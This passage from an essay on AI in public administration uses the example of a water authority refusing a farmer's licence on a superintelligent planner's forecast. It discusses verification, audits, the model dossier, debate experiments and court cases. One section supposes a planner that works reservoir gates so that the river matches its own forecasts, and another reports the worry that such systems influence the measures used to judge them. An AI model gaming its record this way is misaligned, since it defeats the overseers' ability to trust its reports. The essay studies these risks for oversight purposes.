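A large gap in ability between the prover and the verifier may also limit such training. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers that used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the training to work. Hydrologists might be too weak as verifiers for a superintelligent planner.

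### Results that mathematicians accepted before they understood them

Mathematics is the best example so far of what happens when people can check more than they understand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can verify every result she relies on. Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, is meant to relieve this bottleneck. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes the language's design as a small trusted core that checks untrusted proofs. The core tests whether each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

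Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took so much work that few mathematicians bothered. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify her own papers. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the start-up Axiom's system a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean and finds a proof. Human mathematicians add an explanation after the proof has been checked.

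Machine checking catches errors that readers can miss in confident prose. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena.

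The label "checked in Lean" can still mislead. Xena recommends asking several questions before believing it, starting with whether the statement in the code is the one in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

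Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a hurried reader could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

Even an expert can struggle to tell what the code states. Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

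Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He first put the code in a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a bug that undermined its guarantee. A superintelligent planner might find the next one before anyone else, so an authority should run important proofs through several independently written checkers. The farmer would need to hire someone to do the same, since she could hardly rely on the authority's word that the code had run.

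Mathematicians have started to make rules about understanding as well. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions about them. The conference therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video of an author presenting the work for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the submission. Even with these rules, the conference's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

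A public authority could borrow the idea by requiring an official to explain a refusal to a colleague, without the planner's help, before signing it. However, the official would be unable to explain the forecast.

Mathematicians also have more time than officials. They can accept a theorem now and spend the next ten years working out why it is true, and the theorem will be just as useful then. The farmer needs her reasons before the deadline for challenging the decision, and ideally in time to save her crop.

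### From a formal statement to a legal question

A computer can check only what somebody has written in a formal language, and statutes are written in ordinary language. Suppose the law tells the authority to leave enough water in the river for the fish. A programmer translates this as a requirement that the river's flow average 30 units a day over each month. A schedule could then take all the water for three days, leave more on the others, and pass the check even though the fish died. A superintelligent planner might be especially likely to find such a schedule, because it would search arrangements that no programmer had thought of.

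Mathematicians have some protection from their own mistakes, since a badly stated theorem is often false and therefore can't be proved. The law offers much less. If a programmer makes a water rule too lax, the planner will satisfy it more easily, and nothing in the result will look wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal language, but they think a careless one would probably do lasting damage. A hurried translation of a country's water law could also harm farmers.

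The authority can at least keep the translation public. The 400 requirements are short enough for anyone to read, and a judge can decide whether "an average of 30 units" is what the statute means without understanding the planner, because that is an ordinary question of legal interpretation. The planner shouldn't write the list, and nobody should change it after the planner starts work. If the law uses a word like "reasonable", the programmer will have to pick a number, and the authority should record who picked it and why.

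Some legal requirements translate well into formal statements that can be proved. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted the compression program zlib into Lean and then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. An authority could ask for a similar proof about the program that turns forecasts and applications into licences, for example that changing the owner's name never changes the result. This would be stronger evidence than 30 runs with an edited file, because it would cover every possible file and hold even if the system could recognise a test.

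Such a proof is realistic if the licensing program is ordinary code with explicit rules. It would be much harder if a huge neural network made the recommendation. The proof would cover only the name, not the farm's boundaries or anything else that could identify her.

### Why forecasts and value judgements resist proof

A proof could confirm the planner's arithmetic, but not that its model describes the river correctly. Random checks can't confirm that either, because they compare a claim with a fixed record, and no record exists of water that hasn't come down the river yet. The planner's past forecasts are a reason to trust it in general, but they don't show that this forecast is right.

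The authority can still check parts of the forecast. A clerk can compare the readings the planner used with the gauges' logs. The planner might also support a rougher conclusion with an argument that hydrologists can follow. The river can't carry more water than rain, melting snow and reservoirs supply, so perhaps the hydrologists could verify that the flow will be between 92 and 112 units.

The authority could use that range to decide some cases. A farm that asked for 25 units would bring the total to 115, which is more than the river could possibly supply, so the authority could refuse it without relying on the forecast. A farm that asked for 2 would bring the total to 92 and could safely have its water. But the farmer's request would bring the total to 105, and the range contains both the planner's 100 and her own hydrologist's 105, so the authority can decide her case only by relying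 on the part of the forecast that nobody can check.

The river's share is a different problem because it is a value judgement. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees, and prover-verifier games need training problems with known answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, include human judgements in an interactive proof by treating people's answers as inputs that define what is correct. (The title refers to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.) In their example, an AI system drafts a long contract, and a person would have to judge whether each passage is acceptable. Reading all of it would take too much work, so the verifier asks the person about only a few passages and uses an interactive proof for the rest.

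This works if the result is "robust", meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers changed. If it would stay the same after changes to 1% of them, the version that needs the fewest human judgements requires on the order of a hundred, however long the contract is. That version protects only against provers with limited computing power, which may be a poor assumption about a superintelligent system. Other versions protect against any prover but need more work. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method can work for every task. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

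The farmer's refusal isn't robust, because it depends on one judgement, the river's 30 units. Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile results more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. The authority could ask nine river managers how much water the fish should have. This would protect the farmer from one manager's odd opinion, but it wouldn't prove that the majority had struck the right balance between fish and crops. The authority could give her a checkable record of when the managers chose 30 and proof that it applied the same figure to every other farm. To explain the choice itself, it would have to give her the managers' reasons in plain words, which she could read and dispute.

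## Giving reasons for trusting the system instead of reasons for the decision

The authority can't reduce the forecast of 100 units to an argument the farmer could follow, and it can't prove the forecast is right, but it can tell her why it relies on the planner. This is a system-level reason, which justifies relying on a system in general and is offered in place of a reason for the single decision. People accept such reasons all the time. A driver trusts her fuel gauge because it has been right before, though she may know nothing about the sensor in the tank.

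"Our planner is very accurate" would be a poor reason of this kind. The authority should say what it uses the planner for, how it tested the planner, how often and how badly the forecasts have been wrong, and why the farmer's case resembles those in which they were right. Its letter might include this paragraph:

> We use the planner to forecast how much water the river will supply. Before we adopted it, we tested it on old readings that had not been used to build it. Since then we have compared 200 of its forecasts with the river gauge. They were typically off by two units and never by as much as 20. Your application concerns an ordinary dry month, and 60 of the 200 forecasts were for such months.

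The last sentence connects the planner's record to her farm. Without it, the paragraph would explain only the system, the defect Sarid and Ben-Zvi criticised.

### Instruments, medicines and central banks

Courts already accept similar reasons for trusting technical models. A judge can't tell whether a computer model of how pollution spreads through the air uses the right parameters, but Caputo points out that the judge could check whether the agency validated the model, tested its performance and kept monitoring it.

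Simple instruments are easier to trust than the planner. An inspector who weighs a lorry doesn't have to explain the scale's electronics, because anyone can test the scale with a known weight. A scale that is right at one tonne and at ten is very likely to be right at five. But nobody can check the planner's forecast of next month's water until that month comes, and nobody knows whether a planner that does well in wet and ordinary months will also do well in a drought.

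Medicines are a closer comparison, since trials can show that a drug works even when doctors can't explain why. But trial results can mislead, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains. People who volunteer for a study may differ from other patients, and an average can hide a danger to some people. For example, certain medicines can lower hormone levels enough to make hormonal contraceptives less effective. A contraceptive's excellent general record is weak evidence that it will work for a woman who takes one of those medicines.

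Trials also compare a drug with an alternative. The authority could likewise have its hydrologists keep making their own forecasts, to show whether the planner does better than they do.

Central banks largely pass Rost's accountability test because legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost expects all of them to weaken together under a superintelligent authority, because each depends on overseers who can judge the authority's performance for themselves. Legislators might not understand the system's testimony, and there would be no governor to replace. The water authority could switch to another planner, but it would need a way to know whether the new one was better.

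### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo thinks courts would be wrong to insist that agencies translate AI outputs into conventional reasons. Agencies would be tempted to invent plausible reasons afterwards, and those reasons wouldn't show whether the system worked. He proposes three changes to American administrative law instead.

The first is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to the official record whenever it adopted a new AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The table lists its nine parts, with invented entries for the water authority.

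| Part | What the agency documents | What a court might read |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether people actually use their power to overrule it | Officials have changed 2 of 900 recommendations |
| Data | What the system learned from and what it uses now, with known gaps | One rain gauge failed for most of a year |
| Performance | Accuracy and errors, broken down by type of case | Typical errors in wet, ordinary and dry months |
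| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and why the agency used it despite any weakness it couldn't fix | Forecasts made with a broken gauge's readings |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice worsening performance, and what will trigger a review | A review after three errors above five units in a row |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about a single decision | The sum and the readings, but not the reasoning behind the forecast |
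| Change log | Each retraining or new data source, and the reason for it | The date of the last retraining |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system, approves changes and reviews its performance | The name of the official who approved it |
| Supplier | Audit rights, access to data and limits due to trade secrets | Whether outside experts may test the planner |

An agency would need little evidence to justify trusting a system that sorts the mail, but a lot to justify trusting one that recommends refusing disability benefits. People could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the Dossier, for instance if the agency had never tested the system on cases like theirs.

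Most of the planner's Dossier would be the same for every farm, so the authority could write that part once and reuse it in hundreds of cases. Caputo's case for the proposal depends on this kind of saving. He accepts that it fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the Dossier would then be one more layer of paperwork.

### When the system changes

A test from March may say little about a planner that its developers retrained in June. Caputo's second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, would require new procedure when an update significantly changes how a system treats people. He lists four signs of such a change:

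- **Outcomes.** The system approves or refuses noticeably more people, or its decisions shift between protected groups. The agency should decide in advance how large a shift counts.
- **Reasoning.** The system relies on different factors. Even if the planner refused as many farms as before, farmers would need different evidence if it now looked at soil moisture instead of snow.
- **Populations.** The system becomes more accurate overall but worse for some group, such as small farms.
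- **Architecture.** The developers replace the basic design instead of adjusting it.

The authority could test for the first three by running the same set of past applications through both versions. If the old planner refused 100 of 500 and the new one refused 160, it would be hard to describe the update as routine.

After a material change, the agency would have to update the Dossier, notify the public and explain what effect it expected. This is less work than a full public consultation. But if an update altered the standard that the system applies, Caputo would treat it as an amendment to the rule and require the usual amendment procedure, because otherwise an agency could change its policy by installing new software.

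### Deference to audit

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had put the system through a defined set of audits, instead of trusting the agency's expertise or trying to evaluate the algorithm itself. The judge would read the Dossier and the results of an independent check on whether the agency had met the auditing standards. If everything was in order, she would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable.

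The farmer could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not just by saying that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo would give some of the work to audit units inside agencies. He recognises that these units may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots, so he would add government auditors from outside the agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. He would also add a central review body for the systems that affect people most.

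This would give the farmer test results she might otherwise never see. But the court would presume that the forecast was reasonable, and the forecast is the part of the refusal she is least able to challenge. The exchange is fair only if the audits are good enough to find problems that she can't.

A 2006 aircraft disaster shows how badly such a system can go wrong. A British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a safety case, a set of documents arguing that it was safe to fly. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls his official inquiry's finding that the manufacturers took four years to produce the safety case and left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews at the plane's home base had no part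 in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. More generally, auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance.

Caputo's Dossier is better than that because it requires actual tests. A court could still repeat the mistake if it checked only that the tests took place. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the people who operate the equipment a major role in writing them. The water authority could likewise start its Dossier with the ways a forecast might fail, and ask the riverkeepers which gauges tend to clog. It shouldn't leave the writing to the company that sold it the planner.

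It also matters which records the authority keeps. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, set out a framework based on the way English courts review human decisions. They divide an automated decision into four stages:

1. **Commissioning.** Why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it considered and what it agreed with suppliers.
2. **Model building.** Which data the developers chose, and how they trained and tested the model.
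3. **Decision-making.** What went into the system in each case, what came out, what people did with it and what happened next.
4. **Investigation.** Later audits, their findings, and what the organisation disclosed to whom.

The first stage could matter to the farmer. If a consultant's specification told the developers to protect 30 units for the river, somebody made the value judgement in her case before the planner existed, and a court that looked only at the planner would miss it. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what people actually do, which often differs from the procedure in the manual. A log might record, for example, that an official approved the refusal four seconds after opening the file. But they warn against recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters.

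### Deciding what to hand over

A good audit doesn't settle whether the authority should have used the planner for a particular question. Caputo separates routine decisions about individuals, technical rules that depend on complicated evidence, and choices between competing values. He thinks AI could greatly improve the routine decisions and help with the technical rules, but that it should only set out the choices between values and leave people to make them. Otherwise officials could engage in "value laundering", presenting a political choice as a technical result.

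The decision to refuse the farmer involves all three: it concerns one applicant, rests on a difficult forecast, and puts the fish ahead of her crop. System-level reasons can support using the planner for the forecast. They can't justify giving the river 30 units, because a record of accurate forecasts isn't evidence of good judgement about whose interests should come first.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares letting AI systems help govern AI to the way Congress delegates power to agencies that know more than it does. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so clearly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that an AI system could similarly work out the level of risk at which a company must investigate a new model more thoroughly, if the system had clear guidance and an accountable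 person could still accept or reject its proposal. Humans might need to keep making most of the decisions on some matters, perhaps including the military use of autonomous AI.

A legislature could do the same with water by letting the authority use a planner to forecast the flow but requiring named officials to set the river's share in public. This approach works less well for the forecast, which officials would find hard to overrule.

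### Two hundred good forecasts

Suppose the authority counts an error of 20 units or more as a serious failure. The planner could still fail seriously, even though none of its 200 forecasts was that far off.

But a planner that failed seriously 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making 200 forecasts without a serious failure, since 0.985^200 is about 0.049. At 95% confidence, the authority can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. Medical researchers estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/n when nothing bad happens in n cases, or 3/200 here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a report of "no serious adverse effects" also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

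If the planner makes one forecast a week, a rate of 1.5% would mean a serious failure about every 15 months. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the authority would need 3,000 forecasts without a serious failure, which would take nearly 58 years.

Even the 1.5% limit depends on the forecasts being separate tests and the future resembling the past. Forecasts for ten weeks of the same wet spring are more like one test than ten. The limit would rise to about 7.5% if the 200 forecasts amounted to only 40 separate tests, or if the developers had materially changed the planner and the current version had made only 40 of the forecasts.

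Rare disasters are the biggest gap in the record. Two hundred weekly forecasts cover less than four years, and a once-in-50-years drought has only about an 8% chance of occurring in a four-year period. So the record probably contains no forecasts made in the conditions where a failure would do the most harm. The authority could test the planner on readings from past droughts, but a superintelligent planner would probably have learned about them already.

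The Nimrod's record was much longer. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that people widely assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the planes had aged and the air force had begun using them more heavily, so the early years were a poor guide to the later ones.

### What the record shows about this farm

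A record without serious failures is also very weak evidence that the farmer's refusal was correct. The refusal depends on five units, so an error of five would make it wrong, but the authority would count only much larger errors as serious.

A more relevant figure is how often the river supplied at least five units more than the planner forecast. Suppose that happened 6 times in 200, or 3% of the time. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 6%, which is still a strong reason to trust the planner.

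However, the farmer's own hydrologist forecasts 105. Suppose competent hydrologists had forecast at least five units more than the planner on 12 of the 200 occasions, and the extra water arrived on 4 of them. In cases like hers, the planner would have been wrong by at least five units a third of the time. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The authority should give her both figures, because the 3% alone, though accurate, would make her case look much weaker than it is.

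### A general record and an individual argument

Even if she cites the right figure, she doesn't address what her hydrologist says. Suppose he has noticed that a landslide last month sent a new stream into the river. If she tells him the planner is usually right, he still doesn't know whether it took the stream into account.

The authority can find out some of this without understanding the forecast. It can check whether the planner's data include the stream and, if not, add the measurements and run the forecast again. If the new forecast is 105, the farmer should get her water. If it is still 100, the authority can tell her that the planner had the information and that it made no difference. It can't tell her why, but this is still a better answer than a general statistic.

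In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes three substitutes for explaining each decision when that isn't feasible. The organisation should publish stable principles that state the system's goals and what it won't do, send a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have the decision reconsidered. Only the principles are purely about the system, since the letter and the reconsideration both deal with a particular person's case. Abiri adds that whoever reconsiders a decision must respond to substantial points and have access to information about the system.

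Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people recognise power as rightful, and he argues that good performance doesn't guarantee this. Recognition doesn't guarantee that a decision is sound, either. He cites research in China which found that orderly legal procedures made people see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. He also warns about review procedures that are only theatre. The farmer's second look could easily become theatre if the reviewer always adopted the planner's forecast because she had no way to question it. The authority could publish how often reviews change the result, counting disputes about forecasts separately.

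### Outcomes that the planner can influence

A track record is good evidence only if the system can't arrange its own success. Suppose the planner also controls the gates of an upstream reservoir. It could forecast 100 units and then release just enough water for the river to supply 100. Its record would look perfect even if the reservoir held plenty of water for the farm. Developers could accidentally teach the planner to do this by rewarding it for accurate forecasts.

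Rost warns that any superintelligent authority could influence the measures people use to judge it. The water authority can partly protect itself by measuring the flow above the reservoir, having the planner forecast that flow, and putting someone else in charge of the gates. This would be much harder if the planner also advised all the river's other users.

Rost's deeper objection is that to judge an authority by its results, as Raz's service conception requires, people need measures that capture what they care about, and a superintelligent system may understand better than any human whether a measure does that. People would then need the system's help to decide whether its record was good, and an independent reason to trust that help. If they looked for that reason in a second set of measures, the same problem would arise.

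For the forecast, direct observation mostly stops this regress, because the river gauge measures what is in dispute and the farmer can read it herself. A superintelligent planner may predict next month's reading far better than she can, but it has no such advantage in reading the gauge today. The authority can also learn from its refusals, since the gauge shows whether there was enough water for her farm even though she never got any. Rost himself suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

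Observation takes time, and the farmer's crop may be dead before gauge readings can show that she was right. The authority could reduce that risk by letting her pump whenever the measured flow reaches 105 units, regardless of the forecast, although some crops wouldn't survive such an irregular supply.

The regress is much harder to stop for the health of the river. People don't need superhuman intelligence to decide that they care about the fish, and they can count them every year. But the count might stay steady for a decade while the insects the fish eat slowly disappear. The planner might know that the count is a poor guide to the river's future even if no biologist does. Biologists could start counting insects too, but they would still have to work out which other measures they were missing, or ask the planner.

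## How a court should review the decision, and what it can order

The farmer has challenged the refusal in court. Suppose the authority sent her the fuller letter, an official signed it, and tests with edited copies of her file found no sign that the owner's identity had affected the result. The judge still has to decide whether the refusal was lawful, even though the judge can't follow the forecast any better than the farmer can.

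She could take the case in five steps:

1. Find out who made each part of the decision.
2. Separate the claims behind it into facts, predictions, points of law and value judgements.
3. Identify the kind of reasons the authority gave for each claim.
4. Test those reasons.
5. Choose a remedy for whatever failed.

If she started with the forecast instead, she might decide the whole case was too technical for her and defer to the authority on everything, including the river's 30 units.

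### The official who signs

The official who signed the letter vouched for a forecast he couldn't assess, and he couldn't have justified overruling it either. The authority is legally responsible either way, but the judge still needs to know how much of the decision a person made.

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that, in UK law, the safeguards in Article 22C don't cover a decision in which an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced it. An authority might therefore try to avoid the safeguards by having an official sign the decision, so the judge should ask what the official could have done besides sign.

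For decisions that fall outside Article 22C, Huq relies on an older duty from *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected English council had dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with schools open to everyone. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister lost because he had never found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

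Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI system must also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how much it relies on the system. The standard is lenient, because a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, since information about the system may be so central that a decision made without it is irrational.

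The water authority could satisfy this duty without understanding the forecast, but it would need to know how the planner performs in dry months and how often it was wrong when competent hydrologists expected more water. In the invented record, the planner was wrong in 4 of 12 such disputes. If the official had seen only the planner's typical error of two units, the judge could find that he lacked information central to the farmer's case. If he had seen both figures and refused her anyway, *Tameside* would be of little help to her, because it requires the official to be informed but not to explain himself to her.

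Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, goes further and demands that officials do their own thinking. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that some First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but the minister relied on a summary of key ones. Justice Burchett held that a minister must apply his own mind to the representations and "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others".

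Pasquale's modern example is Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which was supposed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if she agrees. A court generally can't replace her view of the facts with its own, so a mistake she approves in a hurry may be hard to undo. Pasquale's legal argument doesn't depend on his dismissal of generative AI as a mere predictor of the next word, which is a poor description of systems that prove famous theorems.

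On a strict reading, *Tickner* would invalidate the refusal, because the official left the planner to assess the hydrologist's report. But ministers routinely rely on engineers and doctors, and the minister in *Tickner* hadn't found out for himself what people had told him. The water official could read the hydrologist's report, notice the point about the new stream, and have the planner run its forecast again. He would then have considered everything except the part nobody can follow, and that should be enough for the forecast. He would still have to consider the river's share himself, since anybody can do that.

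It is hard to prove afterwards whether an official thought about a case. Pasquale mentions a proposal for "thoughtfulness audits", but the scholar who discussed it doubted that auditors could define or verify rubber-stamping. The judge can look at how long the official had the file open, what information he had and whether he had the power to change the result. British and Australian courts can also intervene when an official with discretion follows a tool instead of using his own judgement. If officials had changed only 2 of the planner's 900 recommendations, the judge might suspect that they had done this, though officials would also rarely overrule a planner that was nearly always right.

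Habit makes the problem worse, because officials who have never managed a river without the planner might be unable to do so when a court orders them to. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a similar fear that students who use AI for their assignments fall into "cognitive surrender" and never learn to research and think critically.

The judge should conclude that the planner made the forecast, the river manager chose the 30 units, and the official combined the two. She can then give the river manager's choice the respect that courts normally give an official's judgement, without extending that respect to the forecast just because an official signed it.

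### Disputes over existing systems

Courts already hear cases about officials who rely on automated results that they haven't checked or can't explain. None of the disputes described here involved reasoning beyond human comprehension, so they can't settle the farmer's case, but they show where review works and where it fails.

On 30 October 2026 the Bombay High Court quashed a customs order against Quanta Logistics. The company argued that the customs authority had used AI without applying its own mind, according to Joshi, in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*. Its lawyer showed that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order weren't in any database. The customs department agreed to have the order quashed and to reconsider the matter. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* notes that, because the parties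 agreed, the judges didn't record a finding that AI had been involved, or record that they had checked the citations themselves.

India's Supreme Court did check in a similar case two months earlier, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026, Justice Datta). The judges looked up the authorities behind a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. Some of the cases didn't exist, and some real ones didn't support the point they were cited for. The court cancelled the penalty without considering whether he had broken the law, and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. It quoted an earlier ruling that a decision is void if even "an iota" of fake material enters it, whether or not the material made any difference.

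The fake judgments were easy to expose because real ones are public. Contestability contrasts the fake judgments with a hypothetical risk score, which an importer can't look up. She could challenge it only if the customs office had kept the data behind it and someone had the authority to rerun the calculation. The farmer is in the same position, and the strict Indian rule doesn't help her because nobody has shown that the forecast is false.

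The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what can happen when human reviewers don't know why a system flagged someone. Through most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to spot possible fraud. The algorithm rated families as riskier for characteristics such as dual nationality. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, explains that the civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims weren't told the reasons for a score. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Cofone argues that AI can make it harder for public bodies to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, but doesn't relieve them of their duty to do so.

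The Dutch scores were opaque, but someone with access to the system could have discovered the role nationality played. A judge with no expertise in machine learning might have uncovered the problem in a single case by asking what the reviewer had known about the score.

In South Africa, an automated grant system used simple reasoning, but its rule for counting income and its appeals process were flawed. The government pays a relief grant of 370 rand a month to people with no income, and automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the system could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. People had to apply and appeal online. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including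 those that authorised the automated checks.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' figures, which are that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and officials rejected 99% of appeals. If both figures are right, the appeals corrected hardly any of the mistakes. Telling an applicant that the system had counted her brother's loan as income would have done little for her if nobody would then change the result.

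### Testing each claim

The farmer's refusal contains several claims, and the judge needs a different test for each. The table applies where the authority has already given the best reasons it can.

| Claim | Kind | Reasons offered | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm asked for 15 units | Fact | A record that anyone can check | Compares the letter with the application |
| The river will supply 100 units | Prediction | The planner's record | Looks at its errors in similar disputes and whether it had all the data |
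| The statute allows a refusal when demand exceeds the forecast | Law | A legal argument | Decides for herself |
| The river should keep 30 units | Value | The river manager's explanation | Checks that the manager had the power to choose, considered the crop and treated other farms alike |
| The farm was refused because of the shortfall | Cause | Tests with edited files | Asks who ran them and whether the planner could have recognised them |

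Some of these claims mix facts with values. If the river manager wrote only that "the river needs 30 units", the judge should make her say which part is biology and which is her own value judgement.

Relying on the forecast also involved a value judgement. The planner was wrong in a third of the disputes that resembled the farmer's, so when the authority refused her, it knew or could have found out that there was perhaps a one in three chance that she could have had her water. Somebody had to decide that the farm should bear this risk instead of the town, the fish or the other farms. A person can make and explain that decision without understanding the forecast, but the letter doesn't mention it. A court could easily miss this if it presumed the forecast reasonable because the planner had passed its audits, as Caputo proposes.

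The farmer also needs evidence to challenge these claims. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Challengers who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that ended in a result, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly contribute to this difference. Stewart's coding of the cases may contribute too. It counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway.

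Stewart proposes a right to test whether changing a system's inputs changes its result, without seeing its internal workings or having to sue first. The judge could order the authority to let the farmer's hydrologist add the new stream and run the planner again.

### Letting AI systems argue the case

The judge could also ask a second AI system to challenge the forecast. In a debate, one system would defend 100 units and the other would argue for 105, and each could point out weaknesses in the other's case that no human had noticed. This depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

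Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge if claims about COVID-19 are true. The 68 participants held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and the single copy argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% ended with the right answer. A judge who hears only from the authority's planner could be misled in the same way.

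The newest experiments are less impressive in absolute terms. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs but left people only a little more accurate than guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time.

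Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers reanalysed the data by combining several people's answers into group votes that gave more weight to confident people. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. An appeal court with three judges might therefore ask each judge to write down a view of the forecast before they confer.

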